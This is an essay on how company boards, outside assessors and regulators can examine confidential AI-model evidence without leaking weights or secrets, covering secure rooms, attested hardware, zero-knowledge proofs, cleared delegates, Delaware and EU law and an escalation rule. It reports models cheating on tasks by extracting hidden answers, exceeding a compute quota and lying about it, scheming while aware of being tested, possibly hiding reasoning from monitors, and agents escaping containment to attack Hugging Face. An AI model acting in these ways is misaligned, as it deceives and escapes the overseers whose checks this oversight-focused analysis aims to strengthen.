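The simplest method is to keep the model on the company's computers and let the assessor send it inputs over a network. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, and updated its answers to a questionnaire about its practices.

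METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that the model could complete half of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A board that received only one of them would not have known how much it depended on how METR counted cheating.

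An interface protects the weights well, but the assessor can still collect outputs to distill the model unless the company limits the number of queries. The interface protects the assessor less well because the company can log the questions. An ordinary interface also gives the assessor no proof of which model produced the answers.

Some questions can't be answered through the interface, however long the assessor spends on it. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour mildly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, it might have improved, or it might have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR said that ordinary testing before release couldn't show which, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

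Flow governance was also weak, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. OpenAI didn't use that right to change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

### Apollo Research and OpenAI's chains of thought

A company can also limit how much of a secret an assessor sees and for how long. In 2025 OpenAI set both limits for Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme, that is, whether they pretend to share their developers' aims while secretly pursuing others.

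Earlier that year, outside assessors had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported in the models' system card that METR had seen no sign in o3's outputs that it was deliberately hiding its abilities, but that the outputs might not reveal this. Apollo had caught one of the models raising a computing quota from 100 credits to 500 against instructions and then lying about it. Apollo also noted that reading the models' internal reasoning could reveal more.

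OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes the joint project that followed. The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then measured the rate of covert actions, in which a model withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

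This improvement would look the same in the models' outputs whether they had stopped scheming or had learned to hide it. The researchers needed to read the reasoning to investigate, so OpenAI gave Apollo access to the raw chains of thought during the project but limited how fast Apollo could collect them. The researchers found that the models had become more aware of being tested. The models schemed more when the researchers edited this awareness out of the reasoning, and less when they added it. Part of the thirtyfold improvement might therefore disappear outside the tests, and a board that saw only the outputs would have had no reason to discount it.

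The rate limit addresses distillation by capping how much anyone can collect. If the limit were 500 chains of thought a day, for instance, an assessor or a thief who stole the assessor's login could collect at most 45,000 in 90 days. After access ends, Apollo's researchers will still remember what they saw and have any copies they were able to keep.

An assessor also could not tell from the chains of thought alone whether training had made them unreliable, because that depends on what the graders could see. Apollo was a partner in this research, building some of the training environments and leading the tests, so a board that wanted an independent check of the new training method would need another assessor with similar access.

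### A secure room

An assessor can go to the company to examine material that the company won't put on an outside network. Gomez and colleagues suggest a "clean room" like those companies use to examine each other's confidential data before a merger. The assessor would work on a locked-down computer that connects only to approved models and has no working clipboard, external drives or screen capture. The company would log everything the assessor does. For the most sensitive items, such as the encryption keys for the weights, the assessor would have to be at the company's headquarters in person.

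An assessor in a secure room can read code, incident files and training logs, and follow a suspicion from one to another, so the room is much better than an interface for finding the cause of a fault. But the assessor can still memorise a short secret. The activity log also shows the company which files the assessor opens, which could warn a manager under suspicion. The company should give the log to a security team that doesn't report to the managers under review.

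A secure room is poorly suited to tests that need the open internet, the assessor's own software or months of computing time. The company also decides what is on the computer, so it could show the assessor a different model from the one it sells. A hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, helps detect this because changing even one of the model's weights would change the hash. Gomez and colleagues recommend checking that the model the company deploys is identical to the one that passed the safety tests.

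### Isolated hardware that signs the result

Neither side needs to trust the other's computer if both trust a sealed one. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype on a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the machine's owner. Their audit works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
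2. The isolated environment starts up, creates an encryption key and signs a statement of exactly what software it is running.
3. The company and the auditor check the statement. The company then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test.
4. The environment runs the test and releases one overall score. It signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes it in a public log.
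5. Customers can later check that the model answering them is the one with that score.

For the weapons question, this provides input privacy for both sides and lets the board verify the model, the test and the score. The score reveals very little, because a test with 500 questions has 501 possible scores, so each score carries at most about 9 bits. A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, and extracting it through scores would take nearly two trillion audits. But a dishonest auditor could write test code that hides a small secret in the score, such as whether the model has more than a trillion weights. Someone other than the company has to read the test code to rule this out, and the regulator could do so in step 1.

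The prototype was slow and expensive. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the same model on an ordinary graphics chip. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor that has no isolation.) The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip. A test that generated 10 million tokens would cost only $580, a trivial amount for an AI company, but would take nine weeks instead of 14 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary testing.

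They also had to use a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and compress it. Compression lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 58.9% to 51.4%. A similar drop on a weapons test would make the compressed model look safer than the one the company releases.

Everyone also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found several attacks on such hardware. The company and the auditor could repeat the audit on hardware from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which manufacturer's signature to trust. But this gives a thief more targets, because one flawed machine is enough to leak the weights.

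The harder limitation is that the board receives only a score, which can omit evidence that is plain in the transcripts, as happened with Anthropic's saboteur models. An isolated environment could also release a few transcripts, but someone would have to decide whether they are safe to read.

### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a manufacturer. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, gives an example in which Alice claims to know the two prime factors of a huge number N. Someone who knows the factors can easily calculate square roots modulo N (keeping only the remainder after dividing by N), which is practically impossible for anyone else.

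Bob picks a secret number b and sends Alice x = b² mod N. Alice picks a random number r and sends back r² and xr², both modulo N. Bob chooses one and asks for its square root, so Alice replies with r or r√x. If she is bluffing, she can prepare for one request but not for both, so Bob has a 50% chance of catching her in each round. After 20 rounds, a bluffer has less than one chance in a million of going undetected. Bob never gets both r and r√x, so he can't work out a square root he didn't already know.

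The same approach can in principle confirm any calculation. A company could prove that the model with a particular hash got a particular score without revealing anything else. But Schnabl and colleagues describe existing proofs for AI models as orders of magnitude slower than isolated hardware. Related methods let computers calculate with data that stays encrypted, but Trask and colleagues note that these require either very heavy computation or a great many messages between the parties. Even if these methods were fast, they wouldn't help an assessor who wants to change the test halfway through, which is also the main limitation of isolated hardware.

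### Cleared delegates

It is often practical to have a delegate see the secret and report a conclusion. METR did this when it read the passages that Anthropic had removed from its public risk report. The board or the public then has to trust the delegate's judgment, and the company has to trust the delegate to keep the secret.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains how METR tries to earn the company's trust. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see what it writes. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them not to confirm that they lack access to something. If they denied having access to the unreleased models of every company but one, a listener could guess that they had access to that company's models.

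These precautions restrict access within the assessor, much as tents do within the company. If only three people at METR have seen the evidence, only those three can check one another's reasoning. A board that relies on a delegate should therefore ask that at least two of the delegate's people have access, as it would if it relied on insiders.

Defence contractors delegate oversight of classified work to committees of directors. Under Lockheed Martin's *Classified Business and Security Committee Charter* (2026), at least three independent directors with security clearances oversee the company's classified work. They review its risks, its controls and the results of government security inspections, and they meet at least twice a year, partly without managers present. They report their actions to the full board as far as classification allows. Cubic has a similar committee that reviews classified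 programmes with special operational or reputational risks.

An AI company could have such a committee for its algorithmic secrets. Two or three directors would learn, for example, how a new model reasons, and tell the others whether the company could still monitor it. However, Lockheed Martin's committee does not automatically see programmes with further restrictions, and the company asks the government for access when the committee needs it. Under the charter, the directors have no duty to maintain continuous access, so they may have to know enough about a programme to ask about it, a difficulty that compartmentalization creates for any overseer.

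American intelligence agencies write "tearline" reports, in which the text below a marked line gives the substance of a finding without the details of how the agency obtained it. The agency can then send that part to more people. A delegate, such as an assessor reporting to a board, could use the same format, with the training method above the line and its effect on safety below it. This is better than blacking out parts of a finished report, because the author can make sure that the shared part makes sense by itself.

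But hiding the source can hide how weak it is. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials repeated false claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories. The claims came mainly from one informant, codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence did not let American officers question before the war. The part the board reads should therefore include how confident the assessor is, how many independent pieces of evidence support the conclusion, and what the assessor could not check.

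Delegates must also be free to say that they can't reach a conclusion, because saying so is more useful to a board than a vague reassurance. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that in February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Arms inspectors face an extreme version of the board's problem, because they have to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead without learning anything about its design. One solution is a machine that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. But the inspectors may suspect that the host country has rigged the machine, and the host may worry that it stores the measurements.

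*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposes a method that never records the sensitive measurement. In its marble example, Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the totals match, the bags held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets. If Alice had rigged one pair, there was only a 10% chance that Bob would leave it uncounted.

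The version they published as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and hits an array of detectors, producing a picture like an X-ray. Before the inspection, the host secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the picture that a reference warhead would produce. Suppose the reference would add Rᵢ counts at detector i, the inspected object adds Tᵢ, and the agreed total is M. Detector i then ends with

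(M − Rᵢ) + Tᵢ

If the object matches the reference, every detector ends at about M and the picture is blank. The host could cheat by loading one array to suit a fake warhead, so the inspector chooses at random which array to use on which object. A cheating host has a 50% chance of going undetected in one round and about a 3% chance over five rounds.

Random variation limits how small a difference the inspector can detect. With M = 5,000, the value Glaser (2015) used in simulations, the count at each detector typically varies by about 71, or 1.4%. In the 2012 simulations, the method still detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* later tested the idea in a physical experiment, but on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

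Marleau and colleagues at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, noted that the method depends on a reference the inspectors already trust. Without one, a set of empty containers could pass inspection because they would all match each other. Inspectors might take the reference from a deployed missile, where a fake is unlikely, but they would then have to guard it between inspections.

The host also prepares the negative for only one comparison, so the inspector can't use the same array to investigate anything else. A failed test is dangerous for the host because the picture is no longer blank. If the neutron source didn't work at all, Tᵢ would be zero and the inspector would see the complete negative of the design. Even slight misalignments could gradually reveal sensitive details over many inspections.

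A board can make the same kind of comparison much more easily, because model weights are digital. If the hash of the released model matches the hash of the one the assessor tested, they are the same model. But a match can't show that the tested model was safe, and no AI company has a reference model that everyone agrees is safe. Someone first has to investigate a model thoroughly enough to trust it.

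### Open-ended questions, accumulated answers and remembered secrets

Technical methods work best when everyone knows the question in advance. The UK AI Security Institute thought of its replays of Mythos 5's attack only after reading the log, and then varied the information, questions and instructions. Test code that both sides had approved before the incident could not have included all of these variations. A company and an assessor can partly solve this problem by agreeing on a procedure for new questions. For example, the assessor might be entitled to 50 new tests, each checked within two days by a reviewer both sides trust. Such a procedure still suits a planned series of tests better than an investigation in which each answer suggests the next question.

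Answers can also reveal a secret gradually, even if each one seems harmless. Suppose an assessor knows only that a company used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations for a training run, and the company agrees to say whether the number is above or below any threshold the assessor names. Each answer can halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, so after ten answers the assessor would know the number to within about 0.7%. The company should therefore keep track of everything it has told the assessor and consider each new request in light of it.

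Statisticians can limit such leaks by adding random noise to answers, a technique called differential privacy. It works well for facts about large groups, because noise that hides one person's data hardly changes the average. It is much less useful when the overseer asks about a single secret number, because enough noise to hide the number also makes the answer unreliable.

None of these methods can make an assessor forget an idea they have understood. The company can use a contract to penalize the assessor for repeating it, if anyone finds out, but otherwise it can only limit who learns the idea. The board should therefore send a delegate to read a training secret only when an insider's answer or a test of the model would not give the board enough information to vote.

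## Who decides what an overseer may see

The gatekeeper problem arises because the person who holds a secret often decides whether a vote depends on seeing it. A manager who refuses to show a director a training log has usually decided both that the log is too sensitive to share and that the director doesn't need it. The director can't dispute the second judgment without knowing what is in the log.

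Even an honest manager can misjudge whether the log could change the director's vote, because that depends on how the director weighs a dangerous release against a delay, which the manager may not know. The security team knows better than the director how a secret could leak. It therefore makes sense to split the judgment. The director names the decision and the kind of finding that would change it. The security team explains how the requested access could lead to a leak and suggests safer ways to answer the same question.

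This doesn't help if the director has never heard of the secret. American courts address a similar problem by requiring a party that withholds a document as privileged to list it and describe it well enough for the other side to challenge the claim. An AI company could keep a similar list for its board, with a line for each withheld document and restricted project. The list would be useful to a thief, so the company might show it only to the safety committee.

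### Three ways to settle a refusal

When an overseer and a manager disagree, management, the overseer, or a neutral person who inspects the material can make the final decision. The release example roughly illustrates the downside of each option. Suppose a director asks for hands-on work worth an extra 1.8, and the security team refuses. The expected loss from theft is 0.5 if the access is safe and 5 if it is risky, but the director can't tell which is the case. Refusing safe access gives up a net gain of 1.3, while granting risky access leads to a net loss of 3.2.

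Let q be the share of refusals that are mistaken, and suppose that letting a neutral person look costs 0.1.

| Who has the last word | Expected payoff per dispute | If 20% of refusals are mistaken | If 80% are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The overseer, who always insists | 1.3q − 3.2(1 − q) | −2.3 | 0.4 |
| A neutral person who always rules correctly | 1.3q − 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.94 |

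The neutral referee does better than management if more than about one refusal in 13 is mistaken. But real referees make mistakes, and if 20% of refusals are mistaken, a referee who rules wrongly more than about 6% of the time does worse than management, because wrongly granting dangerous access does so much harm. The referee therefore has to understand both AI and security.

Such people are hard to find, and harder to find if the company chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected. "Entirely" is slightly too strong, since the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tests AI models. But a referee whom managers can replace would have the same weakness as an assessor the company selected.

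An internal auditor could settle many disputes. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit as a function that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. But an auditor is usually an employee, so a dispute involving the chief executive needs somebody from outside. The independent directors could appoint a retired judge for a fixed term, with a technical adviser.

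### A Delaware director's right to inspect

Delaware law gives directors stronger rights to see company records than it gives shareholders. Under section 220(d) of its corporation law, any director may examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. If the company refuses, the director can ask the Court of Chancery for an order, and the company must prove that the purpose is improper. Shareholders must prove that their own purpose is proper to see anything beyond the shareholder list, and they can usually get only certain formal documents, such as minutes and board papers.

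Each director has a right to company information, so a lone dissenter doesn't need majority support. Morris James, a law firm, describes this access as "virtually unfettered" and at least equal to that of other board members. The court affirmed this principle in 2019 in a case against the pizza company Papa John's, according to Duane Morris' *Director Access to Corporate Books and Records*. But Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* concludes from a 2016 case, *Chammas v. NavLink*, that directors should ask for what they really need, because a request for "all communications" might include routine daily exchanges.

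This largely solves the gatekeeper problem for records. A manager can't defeat the request just by arguing that the log wouldn't help the director. The court can also attach conditions, so a company worried about leaks could ask the court to require the director to read the log only in a secure room.

The right to examine records should cover incident files and test results, but it is much less clear that it covers model weights. It also doesn't oblige the company to run a new test. Enforcing it in court takes time, and a launch may be only days away. OpenAI's directors could not have used it to ask about the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, because nobody had told them about the launch.

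Other overseers don't have this right. Safety staff, auditors and the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust depend on their contracts or the company's own rules. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but a company can end a voluntary arrangement more easily than a legal requirement.

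### OpenAI's memorandum with California

Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but not of its commercial company. Their position at the nonprofit doesn't by itself give them section 220(d) rights to the commercial company's records. They rely instead on commitments OpenAI made to two state attorneys general when it restructured in October 2025, mainly those in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

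The memorandum confirms that the committee can halt a release and gives it an "effective approval right" over the commercial company's actions on safety and security. Directors dealing with those issues may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may attend every meeting of the commercial board and its committees. The chair also receives everything regularly shared with that board, and any other information the board gets about AI safety and security.

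This clause entitles the chair only to what the commercial board receives. If executives don't tell that board about a failed test, the clause gives the chair no right to hear about it. It also names only the chair, not the committee's other members.

Another clause could give the nonprofit much more access. Under it, the commercial company must provide the access that the nonprofit reasonably requires to support its mission, including access to advanced research, intellectual property, models and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonably required, the nonprofit board decides, at least on paper. Access to research and intellectual property must preserve their value, so the company can insist on safe handling.

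But the whole nonprofit board, not the safety committee, holds the deciding vote, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the commercial board. The clause concerns resources for the nonprofit's mission in general, so it could plausibly cover inspecting training logs over executives' objections, but it doesn't mention such inspections.

Delaware's attorney general tried to reduce the overlap between the boards. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, serve only on the nonprofit board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had still not named the second such director. Christiano joined the nonprofit board that month and is a non-voting observer on the commercial board, according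 to Stokel-Walker.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for information or more data before a final review had delayed models many other times. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. The right to request information is nearly as valuable as the right to halt a launch if a model can't launch until the committee has its answers.

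It is less clear whether the committee hears about problems early enough to ask about them. By the time of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since May. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier failures to contain the agents. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

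### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes access to source code a last resort. Under Article 74(13), the authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices, can get the source code only if they make a reasoned request and need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Tests, audits and checks based on the provider's data and documents must also "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

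Article 92 gives the European Commission more freedom with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its AI Office can evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information it has requested isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

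Both articles let the authority decide what information is relevant, but it has to explain its decision. The main difference is that Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to exhaust every other check before it investigates a systemic risk. This seems right for models whose dangers may not appear in ordinary tests.

Article 92 has applied since 2 August 2026. Most of the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. For a company whose main product is a general-purpose model, Article 92 matters more than those requirements.

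### California's SB 53 and the draft SAFE AI Act

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety documents. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

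In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes the law's general approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The company decides what to redact and needs no outside approval before publishing, so any check comes well afterward. But a manager who gives a false justification for a redaction runs the risk that an investigator will later read the original.

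SB 53's redaction rule covers only documents for the public, so managers can't use it to justify hiding a redacted passage from directors. The law also gives directors a source of information that managers don't control. Large developers must let staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. These reports could reveal a secret the board didn't know existed, but if they are shared only quarterly, they may reach the board after the model has launched.

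Members of Congress have proposed putting government evaluators inside AI companies. The office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. The evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Two competing bills would instead rely on independent verification organisations.

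An evaluator who works in the company's building may hear about a project that no report mentions, but still needs access to each compartmentalized project, so it matters who can overrule the company if it objects. The draft legislation isn't law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

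A government evaluator may not be neutral either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator under political pressure might be fair in a dispute between a director and a manager, but less fair if the White House wanted the model released.

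### An escalation rule

The EU's source-code rule suggests a general approach for boards: start with the evidence that is cheapest to share and go further only if it isn't enough. Suppose that questions to staff cost c₁ in delay and added risk and settle a dispute with probability s, while a new test costs c₂ and always settles it. Asking first has an expected cost of

c₁ + (1 − s)c₂

Asking questions before running a test is worthwhile if s, the chance that the answers settle the dispute, is greater than c₁/c₂, where c₁ is the cost of the questions and c₂ is the cost of the test. If the questions cost 0.05 and the test costs 0.5, that chance must be above 10%. If it is lower, perhaps because managers have told staff not to talk, the overseer should skip the questions.

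The table turns this into a rule with a trigger for each step. The deadlines are suggestions.

| Step | What the overseer gets | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Records | Test results, objections from safety staff and a list of withheld material | The overseer has a decision to make | Five working days before the vote |
| 2. Questions to staff | Private answers from the people who did the work, without their managers | A record is missing, contradicts another or leaves out a fact that could change the vote | Two working days |
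| 3. Test by a delegate | A new test on the company's machines, run by someone the overseer chose | The answers still support different votes, or a crucial claim rests only on the company's word, and a test could help | Ten working days |
| 4. Direct inspection | A report from a cleared person who has read the relevant code, training records or method | The test can't settle the vote, or it reveals a fault whose cause would change the vote | Five working days |

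The overseer decides whether a trigger has occurred. The security team can object to the method of access, but it has to explain the risk and offer a safer way to answer the question if there is one. If they still disagree, the referee inspects the material and rules within two days. The referee can refuse access if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. The overseer then votes knowing the question is unanswered.

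Overseers also need a small allowance of requests that don't require a trigger, because a danger nobody has thought of won't produce one.

### Applying the rule to a disputed release

Suppose executives want to release a model that has passed the ordinary test in the release example. Normally the board would approve the release on that basis. But the records include an objection from a tester who thinks the model often recognises when it is being tested. The list of withheld material also includes an appendix on this subject, and the company has labelled that appendix intellectual property.

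The test becomes worthless if a dangerous model would recognise it more than about 34% of the time. The objection could therefore change the vote, so the safety committee questions the staff. The tester reports that an early version of the model mentioned a possible test in 60% of its transcripts. The project's manager replies that the final version does so in only 15%. If these figures are a fair guide to how often a dangerous model would recognise the test, they justify opposite votes, so the committee sends a delegate.

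The delegate runs the final model again, reads its raw chains of thought and confirms the 15%. The delegate also reads the appendix, which gives the 60% figure next to a description of a secret training method. The company had a good reason to hide the method but no good reason to hide the figure.

The lower rate might mean that the final model recognises fewer tests, or that training taught it to stop writing down its suspicions. The delegate tries more realistic scenarios, but the results are too close to distinguish the two explanations, so the committee orders an inspection of the training records. An internal auditor, who has access to all of the training, checks 100 random samples of what the graders received and finds that six included the model's chain of thought. The auditor reports this number and nothing about how the graders work.

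The inspection means the committee can't assume the 15% is accurate, though it doesn't prove that the model is hiding anything. If the committee considers the two explanations equally likely, the average recognition rate is 37.5%. This is above 34%, so the committee should hold the model until someone finds a better test. Only the delegate and the auditor have seen protected material, and nobody has received a copy of the weights.

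### Which roles need which assets

An overseer's normal access should depend on the decisions their job requires them to make. The table is a starting point, and the escalation rule can justify more access in a particular case.

| Role | Records | The model | Code and training records | Algorithmic secrets | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | Everything that bears on its votes | Results from testers | Findings from auditors | Effects on safety only | Directors need conclusions they can question, and each person who learns a secret could repeat it |
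| Safety committee | The same, plus raw test results and the list of withheld material | Can order new tests | Can order an inspection | One or two cleared members, if a vote depends on it | It can halt a release, so it must be able to check what managers tell it |
| Safety staff | Everything about the models they assess | Direct use, with filters off and raw chains of thought | Whatever they need to explain a fault | At least one cleared person for each project | They are the most likely to notice a danger nobody asked about |
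| Internal auditor | Everything, including a list of all projects | Enough to confirm that tests ran as reported | Can read them on company machines | Only if a control depends on one | The auditor checks controls and can settle many disputes about access |
| Outside assessor | The evidence for the claims under review | Direct use on company machines | Only for a stated question | Rarely, and through as few people as possible | The assessor is more independent than staff but takes any remembered secret to the next job |
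| Trustee who appoints directors | How directors responded to warnings | None | None | None | The trustee is judging people, not models |

No role gets a copy of the weights, because testers and auditors can do their work on the company's machines. Each role's powers are sometimes less clear than the table implies. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate in Anthropic's share prospectus for its board to decide questions like whether to release a dangerous model. If executives make that decision and the board only hears about it, the directors need information early enough to intervene.

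### Whether escalation is too slow

The last three steps in the example could take 17 working days, which is a long time for a company with a launch date, but much of the delay is avoidable. The company can clear the delegate and the auditor before anyone needs them. The committee can start reading records while the model is still in training, and prepare a test while waiting for answers from staff.

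Some delay is worth accepting. In the example, suppose the committee thought the true recognition rate was equally likely to be 15% or 60%, and could find out which. It would release at 15%, for an expected payoff of 3.4, and hold at 60%, so finding out would be worth half of 3.4, or 1.7. If each week of delay reduces the payoff by 0.2, the committee should be willing to wait up to eight weeks for the answer.

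The objection is much stronger when the model is already running. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within weeks of the 27 June decision not to stop the test. Directors who had first asked for records, then questioned staff and commissioned a test might still have been investigating when the attack began. In such cases, the overseer should be able to order a pause on the first credible report and investigate afterwards. To limit the disruption from a false alarm, the pause could expire after three days unless the overseer renews it with reasons.

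### Whether management can stall

Under a last-resort rule, an overseer can inspect the code only after exhausting every other check. This gives managers a reason to answer requests late and incompletely, so that the other checks are never finished. The EU's wording reduces this risk by also allowing access when other checks have "proved insufficient", but the authority and the company may disagree about when that has happened.

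Under the escalation rule, the overseer makes that judgment. A missed deadline counts as a failed step, so the overseer can move to the next step immediately. The model also stays unreleased in the meantime, which gives the people who want to launch it a reason not to stall. Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI's committee already has some of this leverage, since its requests for data have delayed models.

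Holding back the launch gives the overseer no leverage if the company is already using the model internally, because the manager can stall while the work continues. If the manager misses the deadline, internal use should therefore be limited to the tests needed to answer the question. Staff who depend on the model will object, and some will be right that the restriction does more harm than the risk justifies. They can take that argument and the missing answers to the referee.

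Overseers can stall too. A director who opposes a launch for other reasons could keep raising reasonable-sounding questions. Two rules limit this. Directors must name a finding that would change their vote, and they get a fixed allowance for requests without a trigger. Once that allowance is used up, the referee should be able to declare the evidence complete and make the director vote.
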